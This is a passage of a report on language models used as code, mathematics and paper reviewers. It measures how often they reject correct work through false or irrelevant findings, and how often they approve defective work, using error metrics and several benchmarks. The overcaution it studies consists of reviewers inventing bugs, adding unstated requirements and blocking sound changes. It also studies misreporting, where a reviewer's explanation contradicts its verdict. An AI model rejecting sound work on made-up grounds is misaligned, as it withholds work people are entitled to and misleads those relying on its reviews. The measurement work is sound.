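# Performative criticism and approval decisions by language models acting as reviewers

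## What reviewers decide and how their errors are counted

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check a lot of the work that people and other models produce. They review software changes, grade mathematical proofs, referee scientific papers and check one another's answers. From here on, "reviewer" means a language model that has to judge a piece of work, usually by approving or rejecting it.

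A reviewer can err by approving flawed work or by delaying sound work. Performative criticism means findings that make a review look thorough but are false, trivial or irrelevant to the decision. The term applies regardless of the model's motive, since a model may report a bug that doesn't exist because it misread the code.

### One small change and its review

Suppose an online shop charges £4.95 for delivery and waives the charge on large orders. Someone files a request saying that orders of £50 or more should ship free, but the shop still charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. In response, a developer changes one line of code.

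```
 def shipping(total):
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 4.95
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The reviewer sees the request and the change, sometimes with the rest of the code, and gives any findings and a verdict, which are easy to confuse. A finding is one specific objection, such as a claim that a certain line will crash. The verdict is the overall decision to approve or reject. The reviewer should approve this change because the new line does what the request asks.

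OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide to running the company's coding system Codex as a reviewer, uses an output format that separates findings from the verdict. The model lists its findings, each with a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. In another field, it enters either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The format doesn't tie the verdict to the findings, so the model can call a patch correct and list several findings or, oddly, call it incorrect and list none.

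A clean verdict is an approval with no findings, or with none that should block the work. Human reviewers have long labelled findings that shouldn't block the work. In its guide for engineers, Google tells reviewers to put "Nit:" before a comment that the author is free to ignore (george24601, 2019, *The Standard of Code Review*).

Whether a finding should block the work depends on the approval criteria, the stated conditions under which work should be approved. Under Google's lenient criteria, quoted by Willison (2019), reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system, even if it isn't perfect. A team that writes pacemaker software would presumably want stricter criteria, so the same verdict on the same change could be right for one team and wrong for the other.

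### Findings that should not block approval

Now suppose the reviewer rejects the delivery change.

The reviewer might object that the comparison is off by one, so that an order of exactly £50 will still be charged. Running the function with 50 shows that this is false. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) sorts the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. One category is this mistake, claiming a boundary error where the boundary is right, and another is predicting crashes without any evidence from the code. Models also report false errors in prose. In one case from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a note in memory from a student's request for strict grading, and it called a move in a sound business argument a straw man. Without a note, it praised the same move.

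Or the reviewer might object that 50 is a bare number and should have a name, such as `FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM`. Plenty of programmers would agree, but this is a nitpick, a finding that is true but too minor to justify attention or delay. It takes the developer a few seconds to deal with as a remark attached to an approval, but if the reviewer rejects the code over it, the code needs another round of review. Jin and Chen also have categories for this, one for complaints about style and one for complaints about speed when nobody asked for it.

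In a harder case, the reviewer points out that the function ignores currency, so an order of 50 dollars would ship free too. Suppose this is true, and that it matters because the shop may one day sell abroad. The request still did not mention currencies, the old line had the same limitation, and the approval criteria do not cover it. Jin and Chen classify such rejections as "Added Requirement". OpenAI tries to prevent them with a review prompt that limits the model to actionable issues that the change itself introduced. The currency problem is better handled in a new request.

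The answer in the currency case depends on the review criteria rather than on any fact about the code, and people can change the criteria. Codex reads review guidelines from a file in the code repository, and OpenAI gives "Treat typos in docs as P1" as an example of a line that a team might add. Once a team adds that line, the reviewer ought to raise a documentation typo that would previously have been a nitpick. If a team has stated no criteria, some disputes over whether a finding was irrelevant will have no answer.

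Approving code that should have been rejected is also a reviewer error. Suppose the developer had written `total == 50`. Orders of exactly £50 would now get free delivery, but every order above £50 would be charged for it. A reviewer that replied "boundary fixed" and approved the change would do more harm than one that objected to the name of a constant, even though its review would contain no performative criticism. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained the Codex reviewer at OpenAI, warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The easiest way to eliminate needless objections is to approve everything, so counting the objections avoided is of little use without also counting the defects that got through.

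"Performative criticism" is not a settled term. Jin and Chen refer to over-correction, and *The Memory Trap* uses "over-critique". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that accept or reject recommendations, uses "over-skepticism" and "false alarms". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OpenAI's early code critic CriticGPT, refers to nitpicks, hallucinated bugs and hallucinated problems.

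These terms don't all refer to the same kind of error. For Chen and colleagues, a false alarm is a rejection of correct work, whatever reason the model gave. A hallucinated bug is a single false finding, which may appear in a review that was right to reject. McAleese and colleagues use two critiques of one buggy program to show why critiques can be hard to rank. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other misses the bug and makes two minor quibbles. Instead of using a single score, they had contractors rate separately whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it left out anything severe, whether it contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Because hallucinated bugs and nitpicks share a rating, false claims and true but petty remarks can still be counted together.

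### Counting the errors

Verdicts are easier to count than findings. If someone knows independently which pieces of work are correct, every verdict is a correct approval, a wrong approval, a correct rejection or a wrong rejection.

| | The work is correct | The work is defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | right approval | false approval |
| **Reviewer rejects** | false rejection | right rejection |

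The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects. The false approval rate is the share of defective work that it approves. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of defective work that it rejects, so the detection rate and the false approval rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of rejections that are right or, when people count findings, the share of findings that are right.

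Papers differ on which of the two errors counts as a false positive. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so in their tables rejecting correct code is a false negative and accepting buggy code is a false positive. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so rejecting correct work is a false alarm and approving flawed work is a miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a benchmark of machine reviews of scientific papers, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use "false positive" for a spurious issue raised about a clean paper. Their false positive rate therefore can't be compared directly with Jin and Chen's, which measures how often buggy code is accepted. From here on, this report calls the two errors false rejection and false approval, whatever the original paper called them.

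The table doesn't record why a reviewer rejected the work. A reviewer that rejected the `total == 50` version because the constant had no name would still score a right rejection. Chen and colleagues guard against this by recording right-reason hits, their term for rejections that name the requirement the work violated.

The count of false rejections also depends on who decides that the work is correct. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) examined by hand 50 objections that one model had raised to mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked as correct throughout. They judged 41 of the objections wrong. In one of these, the model granted that a sum about lemon trees was right but still flagged the step, calling its "unit isolation" illogical. Eight more objections were defensible on a stricter reading, and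 the last looked like a mistake by the annotators. The proportions are rough, since only one author judged the objections and they came from a single model. Still, they suggest that most of the rejections counted as false there were in fact false, and that about one in six depended on how strict the standard was.

The clean copies in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues are papers in which the researchers planted no errors. They may still contain the original authors' own errors, so an objection to a clean copy can be right. The benchmark sends each clear-cut objection to a further check, which classifies it as a confirmed issue, a false positive or an ambiguous case. The check uses executed code for numbers, computer algebra for mathematics, and a panel of models with the relevant papers attached for citations and general issues.

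### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose one reviewer rejects 30% of correct work and another rejects 12%. The second may be better at telling correct work from defective work, or it may just be less likely to object to anything. The false rejection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri regard a detection rate on defective work as the minimum needed to interpret it.

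Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on how observers pick up faint signals, pulls the two apart. Imagine that each piece of work presents the reviewer with some amount of apparent evidence of a defect. Defective work presents more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct code looks suspicious and some bugs look innocent. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written *d'*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their spread. The threshold, written *c*, is where the reviewer draws its line, measured from the midpoint between those averages. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false rejection rate, the standard estimates, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

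$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make *z* infinite, so Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction to extreme rates. A *d'* of zero means that the reviewer rejects correct and defective work equally often. A *c* of zero means that the false rejection rate equals the false approval rate. The reviewer leans toward rejection when *c* is negative and toward approval when it is positive.

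"Conservative" has two opposite meanings in this context. In signal detection, a high *c* is conservative, meaning slow to assert that a defect exists, whereas Jin and Chen call a model conservative when it rejects more. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out this conflict. "Strict" and "lenient" are safer words.

An invented example shows how *d'* and *c* are used. A reviewer sees 100 changes, of which 20 are defective. It rejects 80% of the defective ones (16) and 30% of the correct ones (24), so its precision is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.30) is −0.52, *d'* is 1.37 and *c* is −0.16. If *c* rises to 0.5 and *d'* stays the same, rearranging the two formulas gives *z*(*H*) = *d'*/2 − *c* = 0.18 and *z*(*F*) = −*d'*/2 − *c* = −1.18, which determine the new rates. The counts below are expected values, so some include halves.

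| | *c* = −0.16 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *H* | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| False rejection rate *F* | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Defective changes rejected, of 20 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Correct changes rejected, of 80 | 24 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 72% | 82% |

Precision rose by fifteen points and accuracy by ten, but the reviewer is no better at telling a defective change from a correct one. It only flags changes less readily, and it now approves 8.5 defective ones instead of 4. Chen and colleagues point out that a single accuracy score mixes up the ability to see a difference with the readiness to suspect one. In this example, a reviewer that approved everything unread would score 80%, above the original reviewer's 72%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate with the share of correct work approved, is harder to inflate in this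 way. It falls slightly, from 75% to 73%.

Review length can act much like the threshold. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques are also more likely to contain hallucinations and nitpicks. They compare this to the tradeoff between recall and precision. If a reviewer finds more bugs after being told to list more problems, the extra bugs alone don't show that it has become more perceptive.

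Precision has another weakness, which is that it depends on how much of the incoming work is defective. If *b* is that share, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

If *H* stays at 0.80 and *F* at 0.30, a reviewer that sees 100 changes, 50 of them defective, makes 40 right rejections and 15 wrong ones, for a precision of 73%. If only 5 are defective, it makes 4 right rejections and 28.5 wrong ones, and precision drops to 12%. So a precision figure from a benchmark that pairs every correct program with a buggy one, as Jin and Chen's does, would overstate the reviewer's precision on a codebase where most changes are fine. A reviewer's precision also falls as authors get better and submit fewer defective changes, if nothing else changes.

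### When a finding is worth reporting

Where the threshold ought to sit is a question about costs. Trębacz and colleagues write down the expected value of showing a developer one finding. Let *P* be the chance that the finding is right, *S* the cost saved if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Their expression is then

$$PS - V - (1 - P)A$$

The first term is what a real defect would have cost, weighted by the chance that the finding is right. The developer's time to check it comes off in either case. The last term is the further damage if the finding turns out to be wrong, for instance a pointless edit, or a developer who stops reading the reviews. Silence has a value of zero, so a finding is worth reporting when the expression is positive. Solving that condition for *P* gives

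$$P > \frac{V + A}{S + A}$$

Suppose a real defect would take an hour to fix later, a finding takes ten minutes to check, and a wrong finding wastes another five. The cut-off is 15/65, or 23%, so the reviewer should report a defect that is more than 23% likely to be real, even if it probably isn't. For a security hole that would take ten hours to fix, the cut-off falls to 15/605, about 2.5%, so even a hunch is worth reporting. For a flaw that would take eight minutes to fix, the formula gives 15/13, which is greater than 1, so the finding isn't worth reporting even when it is certainly true. The same is true of any flaw that takes less time to fix later than to check, which gives a fairly exact definition of "nitpick". Trębacz and colleagues describe the same sort of case when they say that correct but stylistic comments can have negative value. Their example is a typo in a comment in somebody's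 personal research notebook.

This cut-off and *c* describe the same threshold. In the signal-detection model, a defective change is *e* to the power *d'c* times as likely as a correct one to produce evidence at the level *c*. For the same 100 changes with one-hour defects, and with one finding per rejection, the reviewer's weakest objections at *c* = −0.16 have only a 17% chance of being right. That is below the 23% cut-off, although 40% of all its objections are right. At *c* = 0.5 the weakest have a 33% chance, so the reviewer is withholding findings that would have saved time overall. The best setting is about 0.13, which saves a net 460 minutes over the 100 changes, compared with 440 at −0.16 and 430 at 0.5, even though 0.5 gives the highest precision of the three.

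Different estimates of the harm from each error would reverse that order. If a false alarm set developers back an hour instead of five minutes, because those who have seen a few ignore the next real bug, the cut-off would rise from 23% to 58%. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar argument for their own choice. They accepted a modest loss of recall to gain precision because people bypass a noisy reviewer, which then catches no bugs. For automated checks used while training a code-writing model, they instead accept over-sensitivity to catch as many mistakes as possible. They call their balance for deployed review "an opinionated guess" and let users adjust it.

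The formula also needs a value for *P*, and the obvious candidate is the confidence score the reviewer gives its own finding. If those scores are equally high for invented bugs and real ones, a cut-off at 23% or 58% will discard some of each without changing the ratio between them.

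## Tests on work known to be correct

The most direct way to measure unwarranted rejection is to give a reviewer work already known to be sound, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to argue about individual findings. Researchers also include defective work to catch reviewers that approve everything. Ideally, each defective piece is a copy of a sound one with a defect added, so the two differ in little else.

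Programming exercises suit this design because they come with a task description, a reference solution and tests that check a solution by running it. The defective half can be reference solutions with planted bugs or attempts that failed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 164 reference solutions and 492 AI-written programs of varying correctness. Planted bugs allow a closer comparison, but failed attempts are more like what a reviewer of AI-written code will see.

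### Asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen took over 700 tasks from three public collections of Python exercises: HumanEval (164 short functions), MBPP (several hundred beginner-level tasks) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms). Each task has a correct and a buggy version under the same description, which makes over 1,400 programs. For MBPP, Jin and Chen had to assemble the complete buggy versions by joining the buggy opening of a function to the rest of the correct solution.

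Five models judged the programs without running them, under three prompts. The simplest prompt asks whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no. The second asks for the same verdict followed by a short explanation. The full prompt asks for a verdict and, if the verdict is no, an explanation and corrected code. Each cell in the table gives the false rejection rate followed by the false approval rate on HumanEval, both in percent.

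| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

GPT-4o's false rejections nearly tripled as the prompt grew, while its false approvals fell to zero. It approved 4 fewer buggy programs and rejected 77 more correct ones, or about 19 extra wrong rejections for each extra bug caught. Half the programs in this test were buggy; if only one in ten were, the ratio would be about 170 to 1. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

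Not all the other models showed the same pattern. Asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient, and its false approvals more than doubled. It became stricter only when the prompt also asked for a fix. Asking Gemini for an explanation had little effect, and the full prompt raised its false rejections by less than nine points. Llama became stricter when asked for an explanation, but adding the request for a fix made it very slightly less strict.

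The full prompt made all three models object more readily, as their lower values of *c* show, but there is no clear sign that it improved *d'*, which measures how well they tell correct code from buggy code. With the standard correction for rates of zero, Gemini's *d'* on HumanEval is 2.0 under both the simplest prompt and the full one, while its *c* falls from −0.35 to −0.59. Claude's *d'* barely changes (from 2.6 to 2.7), and its *c* falls from −0.65 to −1.00. GPT-4o's *c* falls from −0.65 to −1.68 and its *d'* from 2.6 to 2.1, but the drop in *d'* is uncertain because it rests on four approved bugs under one prompt and none under the other.

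### Where the extra rejections come from

The full prompt puts the YES or NO verdict in Step 1, before the explanation and the fix, which each come under the condition "If your answer was NO". A language model writes its reply in order, so a model that answers straight away gives its verdict before it writes the explanation. Writing the explanation therefore can't cause it to reject good code, though a model that first reasons in a hidden draft could be an exception. At the point of the verdict, the prompts differ only in the instructions the model has read. Jin and Chen put part of the blame on "rationale-driven overreach", but their design gives no evidence for that.

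Several features of the instructions could be responsible. A request to repair code may lead a model to assume that the code needs repair. Under the full prompt, a YES also leaves two of the three steps empty, which might push a model towards NO. The empty steps can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o's false rejections had already more than doubled under the second prompt, which asks for an explanation of either verdict. Jin and Chen suggest that models may read the longer prompts as setting a standard that also covers good practice, not only correctness. Mazaheri and Mazaheri object that the experiment requests the fix in the same response as the verdict, so it can't separate the effect of expecting a repair from the effect of changing the output format.

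There is some evidence that models wrongly reject correct code less often when they write their analysis before the verdict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had earlier tried the same three prompts on correct code alone, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then added two prompts that put the analysis first. One has the model list what the code is required to do and check each requirement in turn. The other has it describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs under the plain prompt, 28.0% with the list of requirements and 14.6% with the comparison.

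On MBPP, however, the list of obligations raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 36.3% to 51.7%. The 2025 test included no buggy programs, so its results don't show whether the comparison prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or just more likely to approve programs, correct or not.

The false rejection rates also differ between the two papers. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 paper, on what looks like the same task. Even within the 2026 paper, Claude's rate under the full prompt is 36.0% in the main experiment and 46.0% in a later one. Jin and Chen used one wording per prompt and acknowledge that slight rewording could change the rates. The direction of the effect for GPT-4o is the same in both papers and on all three collections, so it is much more reliable than any single percentage.

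### The reasons behind wrong rejections

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. The currency and off-by-one examples above come from these categories.

| Main reason for rejecting correct code | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 589 | 14.1% |
| The code has a boundary error | 553 | 13.2% |
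| The code fails a requirement that the model misread | 492 | 11.7% |
| Eight other categories together | 538 | 12.8% |

Each of the five models claimed a logic error more often than any other fault, and many of these claims included no input on which the program would fail. The last row includes complaints about style and speed, along with imagined crashes, assumed input types, worries about rounding and vague objections.

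In most of these cases the reviewer claimed that working code did not work, which counts against the idea that unwarranted rejection is mainly fussiness. An instruction to ignore style would leave most of these rejections in place. A false claim that code is broken also takes longer to deal with than a nitpick, because someone has to trace the code to refute it. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the clause of the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete input and output that show the violation.

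However, their experiment left little room for nitpicks. The models had to say whether the code met a requirement, the full prompt told them to ignore indentation and missing type hints, and the functions were short. The sorting also kept only the main reason for each rejection, so nitpicks that accompanied a claimed logic error or an approval were not counted. A reviewer with looser instructions and a larger change to review might well produce a different mix of criticisms.

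The mix seems to depend on the task. Chen and colleagues had models accept or reject recommendations, and they needed quite different categories to sort 934 reasons for wrong rejections. Two of these categories cover rejections without a made-up defect, where the reviewer either could not tell which option an excerpt described or rejected because nothing positively confirmed a criterion.

Some of the 4,190 rejections may also be less wrong than their labels suggest. Suppose a task description asks for the elements that two lists share, without mentioning duplicates. Keeping duplicates and dropping them are both reasonable readings, but if the reference solution drops them and a model rejects it for that, the rejection would count as a misreading or an added requirement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly rejected 26.2% of the HumanEval programs and 58.5% of the MBPP programs under the plain prompt.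 Vague descriptions may explain part of that gap, since HumanEval descriptions usually include worked examples and MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence. The rejections also aren't independent, because all 4,190 involve the same 700 or so programs, so one badly worded task could account for many of them.

In the hand check by Mazaheri and Mazaheri described above, 7 of the 20 objections that alleged a logical error in a mathematical solution were defensible on a stricter reading, compared with none of the 21 that alleged an arithmetic or algebraic error. The sample is small and concerns mathematics, but it gives some reason to think that the largest row of the table most needs checking by hand.

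### Whether explanations fit the verdicts and the bugs

A reviewer's explanation might not support its verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o label each verdict and its explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging whether the code was correct. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. But it made over a thousand wrong rejections under the two longer prompts, so these contradictions can account for at most about one in twenty. In nearly all the others, the explanation gave incorrect reasons for rejecting the code.

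Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Of its 147 contradictions, 88% were approvals whose explanation described a defect. The same was true of 73% of Llama's contradictions and 72% of Mistral's. These approvals aren't usefully clean verdicts, since they also give the developer a reason to distrust them.

Jin and Chen also looked at buggy programs that the models had rightly rejected, and had GPT-4o compare each explanation with the known fault. The explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and collection. Symptoms are easy to match because the labels are broad, such as wrong output, a runtime error or a program that never ends, and "this gives the wrong output" would fit most bugs. The explanations matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases.

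The comparison may have been too harsh, though. In the example that Jin and Chen print, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation includes the faulty condition and the correct stopping value, which is all a developer would need to fix it. It still counts as a misdiagnosis because it classifies the fault as missing logic, while the label is "wrong value".

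### Running the proposed fix

When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix, the rejection can be tested, because the fixed program should do better than the original. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter does this by running both programs on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.

In the delivery example, a reviewer might wrongly reject `total >= 50` and propose `total > 49.99` instead. Both conditions give the same charge for any amount in whole pence, so the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the rejection to an approval. If the reviewer proposed `total > 50`, the fix would fail the test for an order of exactly £50, and the filter would again approve the original. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer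 judge again, up to twice, after seeing the failed tests. If that doesn't resolve the case, the filter keeps the rejection.

The filter cut the five models' average false rejection rate under the full prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False approvals rose slightly. GPT-4o's rate went from zero to 1.8% on HumanEval, and several models' rates rose by 2.5 percentage points on QuixBugs, which is one program out of 40. Jin and Chen attribute the increase to buggy programs that happen to pass a limited set of tests.

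These results probably overstate how well the filter would work in ordinary review. The filter runs the benchmark's own tests before overruling the reviewer, and the reference solutions should pass those tests. A team with tests that good could use them instead of the reviewer to check whether code works. Many of the wrong rejections that survived the filter presumably did so because GPT-4o's extra tests checked for something the task did not require. For code without reliable tests, the relevant result is the filter's performance with the generated tests alone.

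### Correct solutions in mathematics

Mathematical solutions are a second kind of test material, but people have to verify that they are correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. The reviewer must name the first wrong step or state that every step is correct. In 1,179 of the solutions every step is correct, so flagging any step in these is a false rejection.

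Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the steps of each solution, with access to the reference answers. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth annotator and then a fifth until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the debatable cases that a working reviewer would have to decide. They also warn that some labels may still be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems.

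The annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer from GSM8K, the school-level set, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. If Zheng and colleagues had treated a right answer as proof of a correct solution, a perfect reviewer would have appeared to wrongly reject about half of the Omni-MATH solutions counted as correct.

The table below shows five of the tested models. The first number in each cell is the false rejection rate, and the second is the share of faulty solutions in which the model found the step with the first error. The second measure is stricter than the detection rate, because a model that rejects a faulty solution but points to the wrong step gets no credit.

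| | GSM8K (school level) | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1 / 88.9 | 4.4 / 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 / 70.0 | 41.6 / 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3.1 / 62.8 | 7.4 / 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0 / 7.7 | 0.9 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.8 / 44.4 | 98.5 / 32.4 |

In the last two rows, the small Qwen model appears to do very well on correct solutions because it approves almost everything. Llama finds a fair share of the errors but also rejects nearly every correct solution.

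GPT-4o's false rejections rose almost fivefold between school problems and olympiad problems. The models in this test went through the solution before giving a final answer, so models can reject a lot of correct work even when they aren't asked for the verdict first. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o often couldn't follow the mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did better on both correct and flawed solutions, and a change in the threshold for rejecting work couldn't produce that result alone.

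Open models from 2026 still make these mistakes on the same benchmark. Mazaheri and Mazaheri first tested three models with no earlier audits in the conversation. On 465 of the correct solutions, Qwen3.6-27B wrongly reported an error 18.5% of the time, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 23.2% and Ministral-3-14B 69.1%. All three detected at least 90% of the faulty solutions. Ministral had the highest detection rate, 97%, but was the worst at distinguishing faulty solutions from correct ones, with a *d'* of about 1.4, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

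Those runs had reasoning switched off. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri switched it on for the two Qwen models, the false rejection rates fell to 6.3% and 5.9%. They also changed the limit on output length, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop fits GPT-4o's lower rate on HumanEval when it compared descriptions before giving a verdict.

### Newer models and larger codebases

Jin and Chen tested models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and functions of a few lines poorly represent changes to a large codebase with hidden dependencies. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their prompt comparison that reports both error rates, either on 2026 frontier models or on repository code.

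*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests review agents on real code changes. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the known bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. An agent gets credit if any of its top five findings identifies the bug, so reporting four invented bugs alongside a real one would not lower its score. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the same model would object to a sound change.

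*VerifierBench* (2026) includes correct work, but it tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, rather than reviews. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected 545 of 1,566 correct cases, or 35%. Those by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 31%, and those by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, rejected 23%. A single overly strict line in a program can reject every case it is applied to, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would reject work they read themselves. The results do suggest that frontier models can still set conditions that correct work fails to meet.

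*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the verifiers that developers use in training, concludes that model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting too much. In one of its examples, a language model checking answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception in the survey is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

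The closest thing to a test of frontier reviewers on repository code also found the opposite balance of errors from Jin and Chen's. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches to Django, a Python web framework. The defective patches looked right but weren't. At every setting, the models accepted far more wrong patches than they rejected correct ones, letting through 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. More effort helped, with the Opus model accepting 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort.

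Several differences could account for the reversal. The models are newer, and a plausible wrong patch in a large codebase is harder to spot than a planted bug in a short function. Exploratory analyses in the Django paper also suggest that part of the imbalance comes from strengthened tests that were too strict. A patch that fails such a test is labeled wrong even if a sensible reviewer would have approved it based on the original request. Django's fixes are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The paper proposes repeating the study on new private code to measure how much memorization affects the rates.

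## Experiments that change the approval criteria

Some rejections of correct work come from the rule that turns the reviewer's findings into a verdict. A strict enough rule will reject most correct work even if the reviewer is rarely wrong on any single point.

### Rules that allow no findings

Suppose a reviewer runs ten separate checks on a change, and each check has a 5% chance of producing a false finding when the work is correct. Under the rule "approve only if nothing is found", the change has to get through all ten. With *n* independent checks and a false-finding rate of *p*, the false rejection rate is

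$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is 40% for these numbers. It would be 64% for twenty checks and 92% for fifty, so the rule is harder on larger pieces of work, which give a reviewer more to check. To reject only 5% of correct changes overall, each of the ten checks would need a false-finding rate of about 0.5%.

Checks in a real review are unlikely to be independent, because one misreading of the task can produce several findings. The false rejection rate for ten checks could range from 5%, if they always misfired together, to 50%, if no two ever misfired on the same change. The 5% covers only false findings. Most code also contains some valid nitpick, which would block the change under a no-findings rule.

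A narrower rule is "approve unless a finding would break required behaviour". For the delivery change, three of the ten checks might test whether the shop charges the right amount for orders below, at and above £50, while the other seven cover names, comments, speed and so on. Only the first three could block approval. A looser rule might count all ten checks but allow one finding. The table compares these rules, assuming that a defective change breaks one required behaviour and that the relevant check catches it 80% of the time.

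| Approval rule | False rejection rate | Detection rate | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings on any of the ten checks | 40% | 87% | 1.4 |
| At most one finding on the ten checks | 9% | 31% | 0.9 |
| No findings on the three behaviour checks | 14% | 82% | 2.0 |

The narrow rule separates good changes from bad ones best, because the other seven checks add noise without indicating whether the charge is right. Changing the criteria can therefore improve discrimination as well as move the threshold, if it removes irrelevant checks. Tolerating one finding works badly because a defective change often fails only the relevant check. The 87% for the no-findings rule overstates how well it detects defects, since about seven points come from rejections in which the relevant check missed the defect and another check gave a false alarm.

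Under the narrow rule, the reviewer will usually approve a change containing a security hole that one of the seven ignored checks would have found.

The narrow rule also can't remove false claims that the required behaviour is broken. These were common in Jin and Chen's experiment, even though their prompts already more or less applied the rule.

### Combining separate judgements

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the published studies on a question, use something close to a no-findings rule. They screen titles and abstracts, and usually keep a paper only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tests what happens when software applies that rule to a model's separate judgements. Keeping a paper corresponds to approval, so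 a false rejection means excluding a relevant paper.

The experiment used 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews, about 360 of which the original reviewers had kept. In the first version, each of eight models judged every criterion and gave an overall decision. In the second, the models judged only the criteria, and a formula such as "(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)" produced the decision.

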